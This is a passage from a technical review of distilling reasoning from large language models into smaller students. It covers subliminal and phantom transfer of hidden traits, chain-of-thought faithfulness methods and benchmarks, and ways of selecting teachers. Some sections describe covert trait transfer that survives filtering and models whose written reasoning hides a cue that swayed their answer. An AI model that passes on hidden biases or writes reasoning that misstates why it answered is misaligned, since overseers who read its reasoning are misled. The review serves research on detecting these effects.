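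The effect was strong only when teacher and student started from the same base model, meaning the same parameters before any further training. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that the student has the starting parameters θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by a positive multiple of *JᵀJ*Δ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is a positive multiple of

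Δᵀ*JᵀJ*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher or sideways, but not away from it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. When the two models start from different parameters, the same change has different effects in each, and this guarantee disappears. Sampled text is also a noisier signal than the teacher's exact outputs, so more of it may be necessary.

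A skill can transfer to a student in the same way as a love of owls, through training text unrelated to it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in a text, then had it answer 11,000 general instructions. They removed anything about counting letters or spelling and trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A copy trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%, so practice on general instructions didn't cause the gain. When the researchers restricted the fine-tuning of both teacher and student to certain parameters, the student reached 59.8%.

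This is the clearest evidence that a student can gain accuracy from a teacher's text without learning from its content. The effect has limits, even when the student and teacher share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to imitate an arbitrary mathematical function, which the original model could not do at all. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text learned to answer in the right format but did no better than a constant guess. It acquired part of the skill only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which can't be read from the text alone.

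### When the teacher and student are different models

Most students in this field come from a different base model than their teacher, and in that case the hidden effect is weak or absent. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. The model could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. A Qwen student of an OLMo teacher that preferred cats named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training.

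A shared base model is not strictly necessary, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of number-sequence experiments with small models under different training settings. They counted how often a student's preference for the target animal rose above that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise among those students |
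|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The counts for different models are well above chance, but the typical effect is small. In Pythia, the strongest cases often needed so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between models than within one.

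Tang and colleagues found that transfer between different models was more reliable when the student wrote the text and trained on the teacher's token probabilities. A preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students that shared the teacher's base had no consistent advantage. This result could apply to methods that also match the teacher's probabilities, but not to ordinary rationale training, where the student receives only text.

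The training method also affects the result. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and confines parameter changes to a few directions. Tang and colleagues later contradicted this by observing transfer when they trained all the parameters. But LoRA does strengthen the effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that had the same base model and a preference for cats. The students named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after the most restrictive form of LoRA.

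In the experiments on rationales, Mistral was used to train GPT-2, Gemini to train Llama, and DeepSeek R1 to train Llama and Qwen. Hidden traces are a poor explanation for gains between models that different. They also can't explain why Wadhwa and colleagues' students did no better with label-like words but Xu and colleagues' students did worse with another example's rationale, since Xu and colleagues' two sets of rationales came from the same teacher. The answer-first habit that Lee and colleagues found also passed between models from different developers, so it probably spreads through the visible text.

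The explanation is more plausible when a model trains on text from a modified copy of itself. If the copy is identical and has the same prompt, the text has no difference in parameters or behavior to transmit. A prompt that contains the gold label or a set of instructions can change the frozen model's behavior without changing its parameters, as the instruction to love owls did.

A student from a different model family than its teacher can still pick up unwanted traits from what a rationale says. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a hidden preference can pass to students from other families through the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, even after researchers filter out every reference to the thing it prefers. Feng and colleagues, in a review of this work, point to subtle traces of meaning that survive the filter, which people and language models can often identify. Rationales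 are also ordinary prose, so they leave more room for such traces than lists of numbers do. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) gives the example of a teacher with a political bias. Such a teacher could pass on its bias through its selection of facts, even to a student that shares none of its parameters.

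## Does the small model's answer depend on the rationale?

Faithfulness is the degree to which the student's answer depends on its rationale. A researcher can test this by editing the rationale and asking for the answer again. For example, if a student writes that a blotter soaks up extra ink and then answers "blotter", the researcher replaces "blotter" with "inkwell" in the rationale and gives it back to the student. If the student now answers "inkwell", its answer depends on the rationale. If it still answers "blotter", it probably took the answer from the question.

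A rationale can have other good qualities without it, and it can exist without them:

- A rationale can be true. After training on correct traces, Llama-3.2-1B got about 5.6% of bAbI questions wrong, and Bhambri and colleagues found a correct trace before a wrong answer in up to 5.5% of cases. Nearly all its mistakes therefore followed true statements that didn't support them.
- A rationale can be convincing. GPT-NeoX, with the answer already in its prompt, argued that a dozen pickles are bad for hypertension because they contain about 0.5 grams of sodium and the recommended daily intake is 2,400 milligrams. Raters preferred this to another rationale for the same answer. But the sodium figure is far too low, and half a gram is only a fifth of the recommended intake.
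- Training on a rationale can raise accuracy. Wadhwa and colleagues' label-first students gained from rationales with their words in random order. Such text is neither true nor convincing, and the student writes it after the answer.
- The answer can change when the rationale changes. A model that correctly calculates 20 − 8 = 12, then answers 28 when someone swaps the minus for a plus, depends on its rationale even though the new one is wrong.

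Whether the answer depends on the rationale matters most to people who use rationales to inspect or correct a system. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) write that people commonly read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer, but that unfaithful reasoning severely limits what they can learn this way. If a doctor corrects a misread lab result in a rationale, the diagnosis won't change unless it depends on that text. An auditor also can't conclude that a patient's race had no effect just because the rationales don't mention it.

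### SCOTT: training a student to follow its reasons

The pickle rationale comes from *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to make distilled students faithful. The frozen teacher was GPT-NeoX, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter T5 that wrote its rationale before its answer. Of 100 GPT-3 rationales the researchers had examined, 42% added no information to the question and 37% didn't justify the answer. They expected a student trained on such text to learn that the rationale and the answer are mostly unrelated.

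Their first remedy changes how the teacher picks words. The teacher has the gold answer *a\** in its prompt, and a second run of the same model has either no answer or a wrong one, *a′*. At each position, contrastive decoding picks the token *t* with the highest value of

log *P*(*t* | *q*, *a\**) + log [*P*(*t* | *q*, *a\**) / *P*(*t* | *q*, *a′*)]

where *q* is the question and both runs also receive the worked examples and the rationale so far. The second term favors tokens that become more likely when the model has the correct answer. For example, one question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Suppose "back" has a probability of 0.4 with either answer in the prompt, while "spine" has 0.3 with the correct answer and 0.05 with the wrong one. Ordinary decoding picks "back". Contrastive decoding gives "back" −0.92 and "spine" −1.20 + 1.79 = 0.59, so it picks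 "spine". In the actual experiment, ordinary decoding produced the remark that the back is not a fruit, while contrastive decoding produced an argument that people need their spine to support the body.

Raters judged that 48% of ordinary rationales for StrategyQA supported the answer, compared with 63% of rationales generated by contrast with a wrong answer. They judged that 65% of the ordinary rationales and 82% of the contrastive ones added new information. Agreement among the three raters was only fair, with a kappa of 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

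The second remedy trains the student to give a wrong answer when the rationale calls for one. The teacher receives a wrong answer as though it were right and writes a rationale *r′* for it. The student then receives the question and *r′*, and trains to produce the matching wrong answer:

*L* = −log *P*(*r*, *a\** | *q*) − log *P*(*a′* | *q*, *r′*)

The student learns to answer after the misleading rationale but not to write it. In the strawberry example, it learns to answer "no" after reasons for "no" and "yes" after reasons for "yes", so the question alone no longer determines the label. PINTO's regularization, by contrast, only makes the small model less certain when a rationale is damaged. SCOTT tags each example by kind, so its student could in principle learn to follow the rationale only when the counterfactual tag is present.

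### Did SCOTT work?

The distilled students all had similar accuracy, but those trained with SCOTT's method scored higher on a simulatability test, in which a T5-large observer predicted the student's answers. Wang and colleagues call this measure LAS (leakage-adjusted simulatability), but their formula doesn't adjust for leakage. That is a serious gap here because contrastive decoding favors words that are likely only when the answer is known, and such words can easily reveal the answer.

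Editing the rationales gives better evidence. The researchers replaced half the tokens in each student's own rationale with random ones and asked for the answer again. For a student trained on human-written rationales, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 1.1 points, so its answers hardly depended on its rationales. Students trained with contrastive decoding lost more accuracy than those trained on ordinary rationales, and adding the counterfactual objective increased the loss further. The student trained on human-written rationales was slightly more accurate than the others. Larger students were more accurate, but their answers depended less on their rationales, presumably because they could answer more questions without them.

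The same students also gained the most when the researchers replaced their rationales with better ones. A person correcting the system would want this gain, but theirs would be smaller. The replacements came from a teacher with the gold answer in its prompt, so they probably revealed many answers that a person correcting one fact wouldn't know.

SCOTT did badly in two later comparisons on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks. Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, trained LLaMA2-7B on rationales from ChatGPT. Their version of SCOTT scored 42.4%, against 54.2% for plain explain-first training, and was also lower on simulatability (32.8 against 35.3). Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception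 Distillation*, report a larger gap for Mistral-7B, 31.9% against 72.5%. Both papers may have tested only half the method. They describe their SCOTT baseline only as adding counterfactual data, and they call their teacher a black box, while contrastive decoding needs the teacher's token probabilities. Even so, the original finding that SCOTT preserves accuracy doesn't seem to hold for every teacher, student and task.

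### Changing one step

Random tokens damage a rationale so badly that the student's answer may change only because the text is garbled. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) makes much smaller changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. Its models, mainly Llama-2-13B, train on their own traces rather than a frozen teacher's.

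For each training question *X*, the model writes a trace *T*. A small editing model alters one to three steps to produce *T′*, and a checker confirms that the original trace is valid and the altered one isn't. The main model then produces a probability for each possible answer after each trace. The loss is

*L* = *L_task* − λ × *D*(*P*(*Y* | *T*, *X*) ‖ *P*(*Y* | *T′*, *X*))

*L_task* is the ordinary loss on the correct answer *Y*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model gives 12 a probability of 0.9 and 28 a probability of 0.1. If the edit doesn't change these probabilities, the divergence is zero and the loss doesn't fall. If the edit swaps them, the divergence is 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9 = 1.76. With λ at its default of 0.5, the loss falls by 0.88.

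The penalty therefore applies when the answer stays the same, and changing to any other answer reduces it. If the altered step implies 28, shifting probability from the answer 12 to the answer 31 reduces the penalty as much as shifting it to 28. SCOTT's objective is stricter because it specifies which answer should follow.

The main measure is counterfactual outcome sensitivity, or COS. It covers only the questions that the model answers correctly, and is the percentage of these for which an edit that breaks the logic changes the final answer:

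COS = (100 / *n*) × (number of answers that change), over *n* correctly answered questions

If a model gets 200 questions right and 170 of those answers change after the edit, its COS is 85%. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the new objective.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, regularized | COS, ordinary | COS, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 22.4 | 85.1 |
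| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 78.1 | 77.2 | 25.1 | 84.6 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 76.8 | 76.1 | 19.8 | 82.3 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 70.8 | 70.1 | 28.7 | 67.3 |

After ordinary training, about three quarters of correct answers stayed the same when a step in the rationale was broken. After training with the new objective, most of them changed, and accuracy fell by less than one point. An ordinary fine-tuned Llama-2-13B would usually score well below 81% on GSM8K, so the results need replication.

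The training rewards almost the same thing that COS measures, so a better test is to use kinds of edits the model hasn't trained on. On those, COS was still 64% to 76%. The models also became more stable under harmless changes. On PubMedQA, the share of correct answers that stayed correct after a paraphrase rose from 65.8% to 86.2%, so the objective didn't simply make the model change its answers more often. However, the method depends on a good automatic checker, and COS rose by only 16.6 points on questions that required finding passages first.

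Like SCOTT, *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026), a system for detecting synthetic speech, combines small edits to the rationale with a specified answer. Xiao and Dang trained an audio model with 2.85 billion parameters to state which part of a recording is synthetic, then judge whether the recording is genuine. In a fifth of the rationale examples, they reversed the statement and trained the model only on the judgment after it. When they later reversed statements using wording that wasn't in the training data, the judgment followed the reversed statement in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.8% without the counterfactual training. However, few question-answering tasks have as clear a link between reason and answer as this one, where any synthetic part means the recording is fake. The rationales also come from labels and measurements instead of a large model's text.

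### Dependence in models that write long reasoning

None of these models was trained on the long reasoning text now commonly used for training. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open models that write such reasoning, including four students of DeepSeek-R1. Each of its 7,186 benchmark items, drawn from seven tasks, includes plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

The model first answers normally. The researchers then place the flawed reasoning at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it continue. Another large model reads both outputs and records which answer each part supports. Han and colleagues count a pair of outputs as faithful if it meets both of these conditions:

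- Stance consistency: within each output, the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer support the same conclusion, or the model openly identifies what was wrong before changing its mind.
- Causal influence: the flawed text changes the conclusion of the model's further reasoning or its final answer.

The test includes only items where the planted reasoning disagrees with the model's original reasoning, because an unchanged answer would otherwise mean little. By this definition, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. The table gives the percentage of faithful outputs for the students of DeepSeek-R1 and for all 12 models together.

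| Model | Code | Mathematics | Legal decisions | All seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.3 | 29.5 | 70.6 | 61.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.5 | 33.0 | 79.0 | 58.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 29.0 | 32.6 | 91.0 | 64.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 27.9 | 31.3 | 80.5 | 56.5 |
| All 12 models | 24.2 | 28.1 | 70.2 | 50.3 |

The distilled students scored somewhat above average on faithfulness, and size made no consistent difference. In two model families, supervised training on reasoning mostly preserved faithfulness or lowered it slightly, while adding reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers lowered it by 10 to 14 points. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09 and not statistically significant.

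Most failures were inconsistencies between the reasoning and the answer after the flawed text was inserted. Typically, the model drops the planted error without mentioning it and gives an answer that the written reasoning doesn't support. This may explain the low scores in mathematics and code, where a model often has to correct an error to finish the problem. A reader can't learn from such text how the model reached its answer. But the definition also penalizes good behavior. If a model openly rejects the planted error and returns to its original conclusion, it fails on causal influence because neither its reasoning nor its answer ends up different. A low score can therefore mean either that a model's answer doesn't depend on its reasoning or that the model is hard to mislead.

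A less invasive test compares a model's answers before and after its reasoning, without altering the reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to commonsense, logic and science questions. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed their initial answer in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for models trained to follow instructions and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The distilled models' changes often corrected a mistake. However, these models were also much less certain at the start, perhaps because they had little practice at answering immediately, so some of the 65% may reflect poor first guesses.

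Their other experiment shows that an answer can depend on a rationale that doesn't fully explain it. They added a line to the prompt saying that a Stanford professor favored a randomly chosen option. Some distilled students then wrote reasoning that steadily raised the probability of that option but never mentioned the professor. The reasoning affected the answer, but a person reading it would not learn that the added line had influenced it.

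### When a separate model reads the rationale

In systems like PINTO, one model writes the rationale and another reads it. PINTO's small model lost fewer than three points of accuracy when given rationales from other questions, so its answers depended only weakly on the rationales. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in a current large model, but also found that rationales strongly affected a different kind of judgment.

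The experiment used 400 questions that each require facts from several passages. The reader, a DeepSeek V4 model, received the passages and a proposed answer, then returned a final answer and a judgment of whether the evidence supported it. Only the rationale varied. It was absent, original, paraphrased, altered to contain a wrong name, date or relation, or altered to imply a different answer. The reader worked from a prompt and had no training on rationales, so the results may not apply to a trained small model.

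| Dataset | Accuracy, no rationale | Accuracy, original rationale | Accuracy, wrong detail | Accuracy, different answer implied | Support judgments changed by each alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 51.5 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 41.0 and 42.5 |
| HotpotQA | 69.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 34.0 and 35.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 78.0 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 and 51.0 |

Adding the original rationale changed accuracy by at most one point. Altered rationales changed 34% to 55% of support judgments and 2% to 30% of final answers, while paraphrases changed at most 4% of judgments. The prompt included an instruction to check the rationale. Without that instruction, altered rationales still changed 10% to 22% of judgments.

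Much of this behavior is reasonable. The single support judgment mixed whether the answer was supported with whether the rationale was sound. When Zhang and Wu asked about these separately on HotpotQA, the reader still judged the answer supported in 84% to 90% of altered cases, but judged the rationale sound in only about 12%. But in the same check, among 42 altered rationales that people confirmed were faulty, the reader rejected a correct answer in 13 cases and accepted the faulty text in 16.

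A DeepSeek model trained to reason at length changed its support judgment in only 2% to 8% of altered cases. It may have worked from the passages and largely ignored the rationale. That protects it from a bad rationale, but also means that improving the rationale would have little effect on its judgment.

### Better answers, worse reasons

Distillation can increase a student's reliance on its reasoning while making that reasoning less true. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* distilled DeepSeek-V3.2 into Qwen3-8B, using two solutions that the teacher wrote for each of 10,178 questions in the style of a US medical licensing exam. Distillation raised the student's accuracy on 1,273 test questions from 72.9% to 76.3%, or from 74.7% to 84.1% when the student answered each question 64 times and its most common answer was used.

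A third model, Kimi-K2.6, then checked the student's reasoning for factual errors one step at a time, with instructions to ignore style and confidence. Across all questions, the share of steps with an error rose from 30.6% to 50.3% after training, although the teacher's rate was 17.3%. The share also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, on questions that the student got right both before and after training, so a filter for correct answers would miss the problem.

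On one question, the student chose the right option both before and after training. Before training, it dismissed a wrong option with a correct statement. Afterward, it confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. Two clinical experts flagged this error. They reviewed 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them and found that error rates rose by about 13 points after training. The exact error rates depend on the checker, but every checker found an increase.

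The likely reason is that checking the answer option verifies very little of the text, since the student can misdescribe a disease and still choose the right option. Training mostly helped the student choose between options it already ranked highly. Of the 159 questions it newly got right by majority vote, 123 had the right option as its second choice before training. It also learned to write like a stronger model without having all the knowledge behind the writing.

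For 4.3% of the solutions in the training data, the teacher had been given the correct option and argued toward it. Removing these solutions cut the increase in errors by about a quarter. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that training on solutions written with the answer already known can make a student model worse at mathematics.

The study measured whether the student's reasoning was true, not whether it was faithful, but one check bears on whether the answer depended on the reasoning. Before it began to reason, the student assigned its final answer an average probability of 0.64 after training, down from 0.75, and it settled on the answer later. The answer seems to have depended slightly more on the reasoning after training, even though the reasoning had become less accurate.

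The increase doesn't occur everywhere. On ARC, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, the error rate fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%. Mistral-7B, a much weaker student, also improved on the medical questions after training, with its error rate falling from 56.5% to 49.1%, probably because it had more basic knowledge to gain.

### Is it harmful to follow a wrong rationale?

If a student model's rationales are often wrong, making its answers depend on them could lower accuracy. Suppose the student can answer 70% of questions correctly from the question alone, but only 60% of its rationales point to the right answer. If its answers depended completely on its rationales, its accuracy would fall by 10 percentage points. Something like this seems to have happened in text classification with Zhu and colleagues' students, whose answers mostly followed their own bad reasoning.

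The drop in performance isn't always that large. It was under one point in Akter and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the models' own traces were usually good enough to follow. But faithfulness and correctness can conflict. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with rewards for both. The faithfulness reward rose, though more slowly than when it was the only goal, and the correctness reward stagnated.

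If nobody reads the rationale, a student that ignores a bad one and answers correctly is better than one that follows it. If a person checks the rationale before acting on the answer, some errors are easier to find when the student depends on its rationale, because a wrong answer is more likely to come with a wrong reason. Correcting the reason can also correct the answer. This only works if the person can recognize the error, which in medicine may take an expert. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether reasoning is valid separately from whether the model relied on it.

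It would be better for the student to reject bad rationales openly than to follow every one. Xie and colleagues tried to teach this by training a student to answer after correct rationales and to rewrite incorrect ones. Combined with weighting the training examples, this raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 58.5% to 69.8%. Large models judged that its rationales supported its answers 81.2% of the time, up from 74.2%, but this measures whether the rationales and answers agree, not whether the answers depend on the rationales.

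The student still struggled to tell whether its own rationale was correct, perhaps because training gave it practice at repairing errors but not at detecting them. When the student writes a rationale and an answer in training, the text between them is always "the rationale is right". The phrase "the rationale is wrong" appears only in its input, next to a rationale that the researchers have already marked as faulty.

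Hase and Potts avoid the problem by changing the rationale to fit the model's behavior. They reward a model for reasoning that lets an observer predict its answers to altered versions of the question. If a professor's opinion sways the model, a rationale that mentions the professor gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and the model never has to follow false reasoning. This helped with cues that push a model toward an answer, but the improvement didn't carry over to cues that push it away from one.

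## Which rationales suit which small model?

A stronger large model doesn't always train a better small one. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five student models on each teacher's solutions. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scores 91.1% on four mathematics tests, and Qwen-3-8B scores 82.5%. But the student Qwen-2.5-3B averaged 29.6% on those tests after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 34.2% after training on Qwen-3-8B's.

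A developer could find the best teacher by training the student on each teacher's text, but one training run for a 7-billion-parameter student took about 56 GPU-hours in this study. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that predict the result before any training.

### Eleven teachers and five students

Each teacher solved every problem three times, and Yang and colleagues trained each student separately on the three resulting sets. The table gives average accuracy for seven of the teachers.

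| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 18.2 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 14.5 | 54.1 |
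| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 26.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 |

A teacher's size had almost no relation to its students' scores, and its accuracy was only weakly related to them. How well a teacher works depends somewhat on the student. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly the best teacher for Qwen-3-14B and LLaMA-3.1-8B but only seventh of 11 for the two Qwen-2.5 students.

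Much of the pattern is the same for all five students, although Yang and colleagues stress the differences between them. Phi-4 was the worst teacher for every student, and GPT-OSS-120B was the second worst. QwQ-32B was always within 1.2 points of the best teacher.

### The rank-surprisal ratio

To predict which traces suit a student, Yang and colleagues run the untrained student over each trace and record two numbers per token. Surprisal is the usual training loss on that token, the negative logarithm of its probability. Rank is the token's place when all possible next tokens are sorted by probability, so the student's top choice has rank 1. The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace is

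RSR = Σₖ min(rank(*tₖ*), 100) / Σₖ surprisal(*tₖ*)

where *tₖ* is the *k*th token. Lower is better. Ranks above 100 count as 100 so that a few very strange tokens don't dominate the sum.

An invented trace of three tokens has ranks 1, 4 and 2 and surprisals 0.2, 2.5 and 1.3. The ranks add up to 7 and the surprisals to 4, so the ratio is 1.75. The second token lowers the ratio the most, because the student assigned it a probability of only 0.08 even though just three other tokens were more likely.

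A very familiar trace might have ranks of 1, 1 and 1 and surprisals of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 3 / 0.6 = 5. The student would already have written nearly the same text, so training on it changes little. A very strange trace might have ranks of 60, 100 and 20 and surprisals of 6, 9 and 5, which gives 180 / 20 = 9. That text contains much that is new to the student, but it is so far from anything the student would write that it may be hard to learn well.

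Both problems occur in real traces. In a passage by Nemotron-Super that begins "But the problem doesn't mention", nearly every token was Qwen-2.5-7B's first choice. GPT-OSS-20B writes in clipped notes such as "Check no extra trick", where "no" had rank 504 and "trick" had rank 1,414. The averages for Qwen-2.5-7B follow the same pattern:

| Teacher | Average surprisal | Rank-surprisal ratio | Student's accuracy |
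|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 3.08 | 48.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

Accuracy rises with surprisal and then falls, so choosing the teacher whose text is most familiar or most novel would miss the best one. The ratio ranks these five teachers correctly.

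Ranking all 11 teachers by ratio and by student accuracy gave orders with an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical orders. Surprisal alone reached 0.49, rank alone 0.59, and a large model's ratings of the traces 0.52. The 0.86 is probably somewhat inflated, because it depends on cutting ranks off at 100. The correlation drops to 0.70 with a cutoff of 50 or no cutoff. Yang and colleagues compared these settings on the same 11 teachers, so no independent test confirms that 100 is the right choice.

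The ratio also depends less on the student than its definition suggests. When Yang and colleagues computed it with Qwen-3-14B and used the result for all five students, the correlation was still 0.79.

### Selecting traces and teachers

In the first practical test, Yang and colleagues kept one of 33 candidate traces (three from each teacher) for each problem. The last row of the table comes from the earlier pairing experiment.

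| Training traces | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.9 | 53.9 | 45.7 | 22.1 | 70.2 |
| Lowest surprisal | 28.9 | 53.3 | 46.4 | 23.5 | 73.4 |
| Highest rating by a large model | 32.8 | 59.1 | 51.8 | 25.6 | 73.4 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 34.8 | 61.4 | 53.2 | 28.5 | 78.6 |
| All from QwQ-32B | 33.0 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |

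Selecting traces by the ratio beat random selection by 6 to 8 points, but it beat using QwQ-32B's traces for every small model by less than 2 points. QwQ-32B wrote 45% to 77% of the selected traces, so most of the benefit came from avoiding poor teachers. Discarding traces with wrong answers before selecting didn't help.

More data can help more than better selection. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 28.5% after training on 5,000 selected traces and 41.5% after training on 55,000 unselected ones. But Qwen-3-14B scored higher with the smaller selected set (78.6%) than with the larger unselected one (72.7%).

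In the second test, Yang and colleagues chose among six teachers using only 200 traces from each. Qwen-3-30B-Thinking had the lowest ratio for all five students, and it was the best teacher for three of them and the second best for the other two. Because the same teacher was chosen every time, this test shows that the ratio can identify a good teacher, but not that it can match different teachers to different students.

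Scoring takes one pass of the student over the text, or about one GPU-hour for 5,000 traces, compared with 12 GPU-hours for a large model to rate them. Scoring all 165,000 candidates with the student would take about 33 GPU-hours. Generating the candidates adds to that total, so the 200-trace version is far more practical.

In a later study, *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains from the ratio. They also chose among 33 traces by 11 teachers for each of 5,000 problems. Compared with random selection, the ratio raised scores by 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B, but lowered them by 0.4 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Their own method, which estimates how fast the student's loss would fall, added 5 to 10 points. It favors traces on which the student is often wrong but puts most of its probability on a few near misses. Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if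 any of five attempts was right, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged over attempts, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable.

### Very small students and long traces

The teachers in both studies write long reasoning traces, averaging about 8,900 tokens in Yang and colleagues' data. That length may itself be a problem for the smallest students. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to competition mathematics problems. It compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B, and separately compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for eight of the students.

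| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
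| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and all five larger students did better with long ones. The evidence against large teachers is weaker. The large teacher gave worse results only for the three students below 3 billion parameters, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B the gap was 0.8 points. Each student answered each question only once, and one more correct answer on AIME, the smallest test, would raise the average by 0.67 points, nearly as much as that gap.

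A student's specialization matters as well as its size. The performance gap between training on long traces and training on short ones was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter student specialized in mathematics than for the general-purpose model of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students struggle with long traces partly because they lack the background knowledge needed to follow them.

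Their remedy is to mix the two kinds of text. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when trained on 20% long traces and 80% short ones, and 43.4 on short traces alone. Mixing 20% large-teacher traces with 80% small-teacher traces gave 45.8. They picked 20% because it worked best for this student on these same tests, which may exaggerate the gain. However, with either mix, Llama-3.2-3B also scored about two points higher than it did with the better of the two sources alone.

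The mixed data also changed how much the student wrote. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 3,385 tokens per answer after training on long traces, 576 after short ones and 1,249 after the mix. In one example, the student trained on long traces kept repeating itself and never finished, while the student trained on the mix tried another approach and got the answer.

### Choosing a teacher by its rephrasings

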